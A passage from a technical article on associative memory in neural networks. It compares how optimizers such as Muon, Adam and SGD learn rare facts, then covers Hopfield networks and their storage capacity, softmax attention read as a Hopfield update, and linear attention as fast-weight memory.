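SGD stays four steps behind, and both approach d². The derivation assumes that pairs contribute nothing to the gradient once the matrix retrieves them. Kim and colleagues conjecture the same result for exact Muon but do not prove it.

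A lag of a few steps seems to contradict Li and colleagues' finding that gradient descent improves at a permanently slower rate. The step size probably explains most of the difference. In the table, SGD multiplies its step size as it moves on to rarer pairs, which is safe only because the common pairs no longer contribute to the gradient. With noisy labels, the common pairs keep contributing, so a step large enough for the rare pairs would make the common ones unstable. Real language data is closer to the noisy case, since the next token is rarely certain.

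Muon's first step also matches Newton's method, which uses second derivatives of the loss to choose its direction. Kim and colleagues give a heuristic argument that no other reasonable way of rescaling the gradient's singular values would recover more pairs in one step. But this assumes the embeddings have no preferred direction. Unlike Muon, Newton's method adjusts when embeddings are longer in some directions than in others. In their experiments, the gap between the two methods widened as the output embeddings became more uneven, and trained embeddings are uneven.

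### Why Adam depends on the coordinates

Most language models have been trained with Adam, which rescales the update to each matrix entry separately. Theoretical work often replaces Adam with SignGD, a simpler relative that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. Whether SignGD learns rare and common pairs equally well depends on how the embeddings are oriented relative to the coordinate axes.

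In a small example, two pairs have frequencies 0.9 and 0.1, and each key equals its value. If the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the update is diagonal with entries 0.9 and 0.1. Replacing the entries by their signs gives the identity matrix, which stores both pairs equally well. If the vectors are rotated to (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), the update has rows (0.612, 0.384) and (0.384, 0.388). These entries are all positive, so taking their signs gives a matrix of ones. With that matrix, the common pair scores 1.96, but the rare key scores 0.04 with its own value and 0.28 with the other, so retrieval fails for the rare pair. Muon produces the identity matrix in both cases.

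Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, prove a general version for K facts with orthonormal embeddings. They take one training step, large enough for the best-learned fact to reach a probability of at least 1 − ε, and compare the worst-learned fact's probability with it. The two are almost equal with Muon, but with gradient descent the worst-learned fact's probability shrinks towards zero as K grows. If a fifth of the facts make up 80% of the data, it falls roughly as K^(−0.94), which is hardly better than guessing. SignGD matches Muon for some embeddings, but for others the worst-learned fact's probability falls as K^(−0.3).

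Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion by modifying SignGD. Their version first rotates the gradient into the coordinates of the facts and performs as well as Muon, but it requires knowing the embeddings of every fact in advance. These proofs omit the running averages that Adam and Muon use in practice. In simulations with 100 facts, the full AdamW optimizer, a common variant of Adam, still oscillated and learned the groups unevenly.

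### Muon in language models

Wang and colleagues also tested which matrices of a language model benefit from Muon. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on web text, using Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest. The table gives the loss on held-out text after 10,000 steps for a version with an ordinary MLP and one with a gated MLP, which multiplies its hidden units by a second linear function of the input.

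| Matrices trained with Muon | Ordinary MLP | Gated MLP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.924 | 3.884 |
| Query and key | 3.893 | 3.852 |
| Value and output | 3.764 | 3.687 |
| Value, output and MLP | 3.586 | 3.531 |
| All attention and MLP matrices | 3.565 | 3.513 |

Using Muon for the value, output and MLP matrices achieves about 95% of the full improvement. Using it for the query and key matrices helps much less, even though they have as many parameters as the value and output matrices. A model with 0.7 billion parameters gave similar results.

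Wang and colleagues take this as support for the memory interpretation, because they count only the value, output and MLP matrices as associative memories. The result fits less well with the view that query-key matrices also store pairs. Query-key matrices may match tokens by a general rule, without storing a long list of rare, arbitrary pairs that Muon could strengthen. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and lower loss alone doesn't show that rare pairs caused the gain.

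In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues tested rare facts directly by training models of the same size to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, whose frequencies in the data followed a power law. SGD, Adam and Muon all learned the facts about people who appeared often almost perfectly. For people who appeared rarely, SGD did worst, Adam did better, and Muon did clearly better than both, with less variation between runs. Using Muon only for the value, output and MLP matrices again produced most of the benefit, while using it only for the query and key matrices produced little.

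The trained weights also fit the proposed mechanism. Across ten random starts, Muon's value, output and MLP matrices had more even singular values than Adam's from the beginning of training. The theory's assumption of orthogonal embeddings has some support too. For 3,000 facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, the MLP's key vectors were close to 90 degrees apart on average, and so were its value vectors. However, an average can hide small groups of similar facts, where a common pair would interfere most with a rare one.

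## Hopfield networks and memory held in the context

In an induction task, a transformer has to hold the pair "a, then b" in the states it computes while reading, because the weights cannot contain it in advance. Attention over those states is also an associative memory. Much of the theory behind this memory comes from Hopfield networks, which store patterns in a sum of outer products but recall them differently from the weight matrices discussed so far.

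### The Hopfield network

John Hopfield introduced his network in 1982. It has d neurons, each with the value +1 or −1, and it stores n patterns ξ₁, …, ξₙ, which are vectors of d such values. Its weight matrix is

W = Σ_i ξ_i ξ_iᵀ,

the plain sum with each pattern as both key and value. Tying a pattern to itself is useful when the input is incomplete or noisy, because the network can then restore the original.

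Recall takes repeated updates. Each neuron in turn takes the sign of its entry in Wx, where x is the current state, until nothing changes. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, describe the process with an energy that decreases whenever a neuron changes:

E = −½ xᵀWx = −½ Σ_i (ξ_iᵀx)².

For example, a network of eight neurons can store the patterns ξ₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1) and ξ₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1). If it starts from ξ₁ with the first entry flipped, its state x has inner products of 6 and −2 with the two patterns, so Wx = 6ξ₁ − 2ξ₂. The first entry of Wx is 4, which switches the first neuron back to +1. The other neurons already have the right sign, so the network recovers ξ₁, and the energy falls from −20 to −32.

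The network can store about 0.14d random patterns if a small fraction of neurons can be wrong. Beyond that, neighbouring memories merge into states that match none of the patterns. The limits are lower for recall without errors. *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues, 2017) gives them as d/(2 log d) patterns if one given pattern has to be stable, and d/(4 log d) if all of them do. At d = 128, the three limits are about 18, 13 and 7 patterns.

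### Why patterns and pairs have different capacities

The plain sum can retrieve around 350 key-value pairs at the same width, although it uses the same storage rule. The two memories differ in how their output is decoded. With n random pairs, the retrieved vector Wu is the correct value plus a noise vector about √(n/d) times as long. For 350 pairs at d = 128, the noise is 1.65 times as long as the value. Top-1 retrieval still works because each score is an inner product over all d coordinates, which averages out most of the noise and leaves only √n/d in the score.

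A Hopfield network can't average this way, since each neuron's sign is computed from a single noisy coordinate. The relative noise in each coordinate is √(n/d), and the largest of d such errors is about √(2 log d) times that. Setting this largest error equal to 1 gives n = d/(2 log d), the limit for one pattern to be stable. For all n patterns to be stable, nd signs must be right instead of d, which roughly doubles the logarithm and halves the capacity.

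Barnfield and colleagues describe the difference as one of decoding. Their memory's output is one of n values in a fixed vocabulary, whereas a Hopfield network must recover one of the 2^d corners of a hypercube. The vocabulary is kept outside the matrix, so the matrix stores only the value assigned to each key. That takes log₂ n bits per pair, compared with d bits for a complete Hopfield pattern.

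The two capacities are similar when measured in bits. A Hopfield network with 0.14d patterns holds about 0.14d² bits, or 0.14 per matrix entry (twice that per independent entry, because W is symmetric). The plain sum of pairs holds 0.18 bits per entry. So the gap between order d patterns and order d²/log d pairs is mostly due to the different sizes of the stored items.

### Sharper energies

The product Wx equals Σ_i (ξ_iᵀx) ξ_i, so each pattern influences the update in proportion to its overlap with the state. If the state is one of the patterns and d = 128, that pattern has an overlap of 128 and the others typically have about 11, or 9% as much. A few dozen of these small contributions together are enough to flip some neurons.

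Krotov and Hopfield reduce them by changing the energy to

E = −Σ_i F(ξ_iᵀx), with F(z) = z^p.

They call the result a dense associative memory. The standard network is the case p = 2, up to a constant factor. Each pattern's influence is roughly proportional to its overlap raised to the power p − 1. For p = 3, a typical wrong pattern therefore has 0.8% of the right one's influence, compared with 9% for p = 2. Capacity grows in proportion to d^(p−1). Demircigil and colleagues proved this scaling for a closely related model and then replaced the power with an exponential, which makes the capacity exponential in d. The table applies the limiting formulas to a network of 128 neurons.

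| Energy term F(z) | Patterns stored without errors | Bits in those patterns |
|---|---|---|
| z² | 13 | 1,700 |
| z³ | 560 | 72,000 |
| z⁴ | 14,400 | 1.8 million |
| e^z | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2.4 × 10²¹ |

At the limit in the last row, the patterns are stable, but the network can correct errors only if it stores fewer patterns. By the formula Demircigil and colleagues prove, updating each neuron once restores a pattern with a random 10% of its neurons wrong when the network stores up to about 17 billion patterns, and one with 25% wrong when it stores up to about 4,300.

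Higher powers also remove a limitation of linear memories. The four facts about where Jack and Alice were born and worked have the structure of XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Krotov and Hopfield store the four lines of its truth table as patterns of three neurons. With p = 2, all states have the same energy, so the energy doesn't determine the output. With p = 3, the network gives the correct output for every line.

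The extra capacity requires extra storage. For p > 2, a d by d matrix is no longer enough, and its equivalent is an array with d^p entries. The array holds on the order of d^(p−1) patterns of d bits each, so the number of bits per entry is still constant. *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about a version with hidden neurons, which has more connections but stores no more information in each one. The exponential energy has to be computed from the patterns themselves, so the network needs a separate copy of each.

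*On associative neural networks for sparse patterns with huge capacities* (2026) applies the sharper energies to patterns with few active neurons, like those in Willshaw's associative net. In *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity*, Kafraj, Krotov and Latham (2026) describe a network that doesn't need a separate hidden neuron for each memory. The matrix that connects its hidden neurons to one another through the visible layer is close to the identity, so every on/off combination of the hidden neurons is stable. With 50 hidden neurons and 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the network settled into 57,913 distinct states.

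These combinations share a structure, however, because each stable state is a sum of some of the 50 vectors that the network has learned. The induction head's query-key matrix similarly approaches a general rule when a sum of outer products approaches the identity.

### Softmax attention as a Hopfield update

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, adapted the exponential energy to states and patterns with continuous values. They took the logarithm of the exponential sum and added a term that keeps the state from growing without limit. Apart from constants,

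E(x) = −(1/β) log Σ_i exp(β ξ_iᵀx) + ½ xᵀx,

where β controls how sharply the memory favours the largest overlap. The gradient of the first term is −Σ_i a_i ξ_i, where the a_i are the softmax weights of the numbers β ξ_iᵀx. The gradient of the second term is x. A gradient step of size one therefore gives

x_new = x − (x − Σ_i a_i ξ_i) = Σ_i a_i ξ_i.

This step never raises the energy. The first term is concave, so it lies on or below its tangent at the current state, and x_new minimizes the sum of that tangent and ½ xᵀx.

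The new state is a softmax-weighted average, just as in attention. If the patterns are W_K x_s, one for each position s in the context, the starting state is W_Q x_t, and β is one over the square root of the head's dimension, then the weights a_s are exactly the head's attention weights. The Hopfield update returns Σ_s a_s W_K x_s, whereas the head adds Σ_s a_s W_OV x_s to the residual stream.

### How many patterns attention can separate

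Ramsauer and colleagues prove exponential capacity for random patterns on a sphere whose radius grows as √d. They count a pattern as stored if every state in some region around it converges to a single point in that region, and the regions of different patterns don't overlap. With probability at least 1 − δ, the network can store at least √δ · c^((d−1)/4) patterns, where c depends on β, the radius, the dimension d and δ.

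This guarantee is weak at small sizes. In the theorem's two examples, both with β = 1 and δ = 0.001, it covers only about 7 patterns for d = 20 and c = 3.15, and about 11 shorter patterns for d = 75 and c = 1.37.

Lucibello and Mézard (2023), in *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*, use statistical physics to calculate sharper thresholds. Suppose there are e^(αd) Gaussian patterns with squared length about d. A pattern's overlap with itself is about d, while its largest overlap with any other is about d√(2α). For β ≥ 1, a typical pattern can therefore be retrieved if α is below 1/2. They show that all patterns can be retrieved at least up to α = (log 2)/4, or about 0.17. Patterns of exactly equal length have no such ceiling, because capacity keeps growing with β, but each pattern's region of attraction becomes very small.

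Transformers divide scores by √d, so the number of retrievable patterns grows like e^(β̃√d), where β̃ is the factor that remains after the division. In a 64-dimensional head with β̃ = 1, a perfect match scores 64/8 = 8, so the limit is about e⁸, or 3,000 positions. Without the division, it would be e³², or about 8 × 10¹³. Training can offset the division by enlarging the query-key matrix. Doubling all the scores would raise the limit to e¹⁶, or about 9 million.

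These figures assume random keys. In a real context, several positions may have similar key states, and the update then returns a mixture of those states. Ramsauer and colleagues call such mixtures metastable states. They measured these mixtures in pretrained BERT models by counting the positions needed to reach 90% of a head's attention. Most heads averaged over several positions. Many heads in the lower layers spread 90% of their attention over more than half of the sequence, while heads that needed at most 1/32 of the sequence were common in the middle layers. An induction head that attends to one position is therefore closer to Hopfield retrieval than a typical BERT head.

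*Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) treats such mixtures as a drawback of the softmax and proposes memories that can retrieve a pattern exactly. In a language model, however, a head may be useful because it averages, so mixing isn't necessarily a fault.

### Storage that grows with the context

In attention, the stored patterns are the context's states, and the model keeps each one separately. A 64-dimensional head stores 64 numbers for the key and 64 for the value at every position. After 1,536 positions, it has stored as many numbers as its two weight matrices contain at d = 768. Adding a new pair doesn't change the old ones, so interference arises only at reading, when other positions receive some of the softmax weight.

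Linear attention avoids the growing store. It replaces the exponential of the score between a query q and a key k_s by an inner product φ(k_s)ᵀφ(q), where φ is a fixed function applied to each vector. Leaving out the division that makes the weights sum to one, the output is

Σ_s v_s (φ(k_s)ᵀφ(q)) = (Σ_s v_s φ(k_s)ᵀ) φ(q).

The bracket is a correlation matrix memory. The model can update it at each position by

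W_t = W_(t−1) + v_t φ(k_t)ᵀ

and then discard the position. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, show that this is equivalent to a design from the early 1990s, in which a slow network, trained by gradient descent, writes the "fast weights" of another network while processing a sequence. The ordinary weights of the transformer are the slow ones here, and W_t is the fast one.

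Because W_t has a fixed size, its capacity is that of a linear memory. For random pairs in 64 dimensions with φ as the identity, the limiting formulas give about 110 pairs for the plain sum and about 350 for the best possible matrix, compared with about 3,000 positions for softmax attention. A φ that maps to more dimensions would increase the capacity, but also the size of the matrix. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) instead combines the Hopfield update with continuous attention to reduce memory use.

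### Correcting an old entry

The additive rule also can't replace a value. If a text links a key first to v₁ and later to v₂, the matrix returns v₁ + v₂. Schlag and colleagues therefore use a version of the delta rule. Writing k for φ(k_t),

W_t = W_(t−1) + η_t (v_t − W_(t−1)k) kᵀ.

*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) derives this update from a regression problem, as one gradient step on the squared error ½‖v_t − Wk‖². If the matrix already returns the right value, the error is zero and nothing changes, whereas the additive rule would store the pair a second time. If k has length one and η_t = 1, the key returns exactly v_t after the update. The update has the same form as a ROME edit with the simplest choice of g. The network computes the step size η_t for each position, so it can learn how strongly to overwrite.

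When keys overlap, writing a new pair can weaken the recall of an earlier one. Suppose the keys are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), as before, with orthonormal values, and the pairs are written in that order with η_t = 1. The second key then returns v₂ exactly, but the first returns 0.64v₁ + 0.6v₂. Under the additive rule it would return v₁ + 0.6v₂, so the lead of v₁ over v₂ has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.04. Repeated updates on both pairs would converge to the matrix that returns both values exactly, but a model that processes a text once can update on each pair only when it occurs.

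Softmax attention doesn't overwrite earlier pairs either. If "a" is followed first by "b" and later by "c", and the two keys match equally well, the head gives each position half the weight. It can give more weight to the more recent pair only if its scores depend on position. Schlag and colleagues report benefits from their methods on synthetic retrieval, machine translation and language modelling.

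### Both memories in the induction circuit

The induction circuit combines a memory in the weights with one in the context. When token b follows token a in the context, the state at b's position holds this pair for the second head, with the remapped embedding Φ₁w_E(a) as the key and w_E(b) as the value.

When a appears again, the current state contains w_E(a) but not this key. The query-key matrix W_K² supplies the missing link, because

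(W_K²)ᵀ w_E(a) ≈ Φ₁w_E(a),

up to scale. The weights turn the current token into the key under which the context holds its successor, and the softmax then finds the position with that key.

Linear attention would use the same weights, but would store the pair as the term W_OV w_E(b)(Φ₁w_E(a))ᵀ in its fast matrix. That matrix would also hold every other pair in the context, including many that the head never needs.

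### How far the analogy holds

According to *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks*, the update matches a single attention head with identity projections. Such a head couldn't perform induction. The second a would match both itself and the earlier a, because their states contain the same embedding, so the head would return a instead of b. Ramsauer and colleagues use learned projections to map states and patterns into a common space before the update. The Hopfield theory then describes retrieval in that space, but the weights determine which vectors match there.

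A trained head also returns values that differ from its keys, and the energy argument doesn't cover this case. If a context memory stores u₂ as the value for key u₁ and u₁ as the value for key u₂, with orthogonal keys and a very sharp softmax, repeated updates would alternate between the two vectors forever. No energy could then fall at every step. The convergence theorem applies only when the update returns the same patterns it compares with the state.

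One reply is to treat a key and its value as two parts of one pattern. Krotov and Hopfield classify images this way: they store each image with its label attached, and the network fills in the label for a new image. Ramsauer and colleagues similarly describe a layer that compares a new input with only the inputs of stored examples and returns only their labels. In induction, the state at b's position is such a pattern, with the remapped a as the cue and b as the completion. This accounts for values that differ from their keys, but the head still doesn't return the complete pattern as a Hopfield network would.

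A smaller problem is that Hopfield recall repeats its update until the state settles, while an attention head makes only one update. Ramsauer and colleagues define a pattern's separation as its inner product with itself minus its largest inner product with any other pattern. They prove that the error after one update shrinks exponentially as β times this separation grows, provided the starting state is close enough to the pattern. Krotov and Hopfield also used only one update in their digit classifier. With p = 3 and 2,000 memories, its test error was below 1.6% in every run, slightly better than with p = 2. When patterns are poorly separated, further updates could change the result. The next layer of a transformer doesn't provide these updates because it has its own weights.

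Kafraj and colleagues cite work that treats a transformer's attention and feed-forward computations as steps in minimizing one global energy. This would require weight constraints that ordinary training doesn't impose. For example, the output-value matrix would have to be related to the query-key matrix, but in the induction circuit the two store different pairs.

### Layers built on the analogy

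Ramsauer and colleagues also built network layers from their update. One type uses a learned query to summarize a set of inputs, which serve as the stored patterns. In another type, the stored patterns are training examples or learned vectors. This second type can replace a fully connected layer, in which case its memory is in the weights instead of the context. Both types use the same softmax lookup.

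They tested the first type on multiple-instance learning, where each set of items has a single label. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve in percent, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Data set | Hopfield layer | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger images | 91.3 | 91.0 |
| Elephant images | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Breast cancer images | 89.5 | 88.0 |
| Fox images | 64.1 | 73.8 |

The three wins are small, and for tigers and elephants the difference is within the reported variation. On immune-system data with about 300,000 sequences per person, a network with a Hopfield layer scored 83.2 and a support vector machine scored 82.5, a difference also within the variation. Across 75 small classification data sets, the Hopfield network had the best average rank, but its lead over the next three methods was not statistically significant. It also achieved the best results so far on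 two of four drug-design data sets.

These results show that a softmax memory performs competitively as a layer, including on sets far larger than a Hopfield matrix of the same width could store. They are weak evidence for the energy theory, because the layers use essentially the same operation as attention and the experiments don't compare them with ordinary attention layers.
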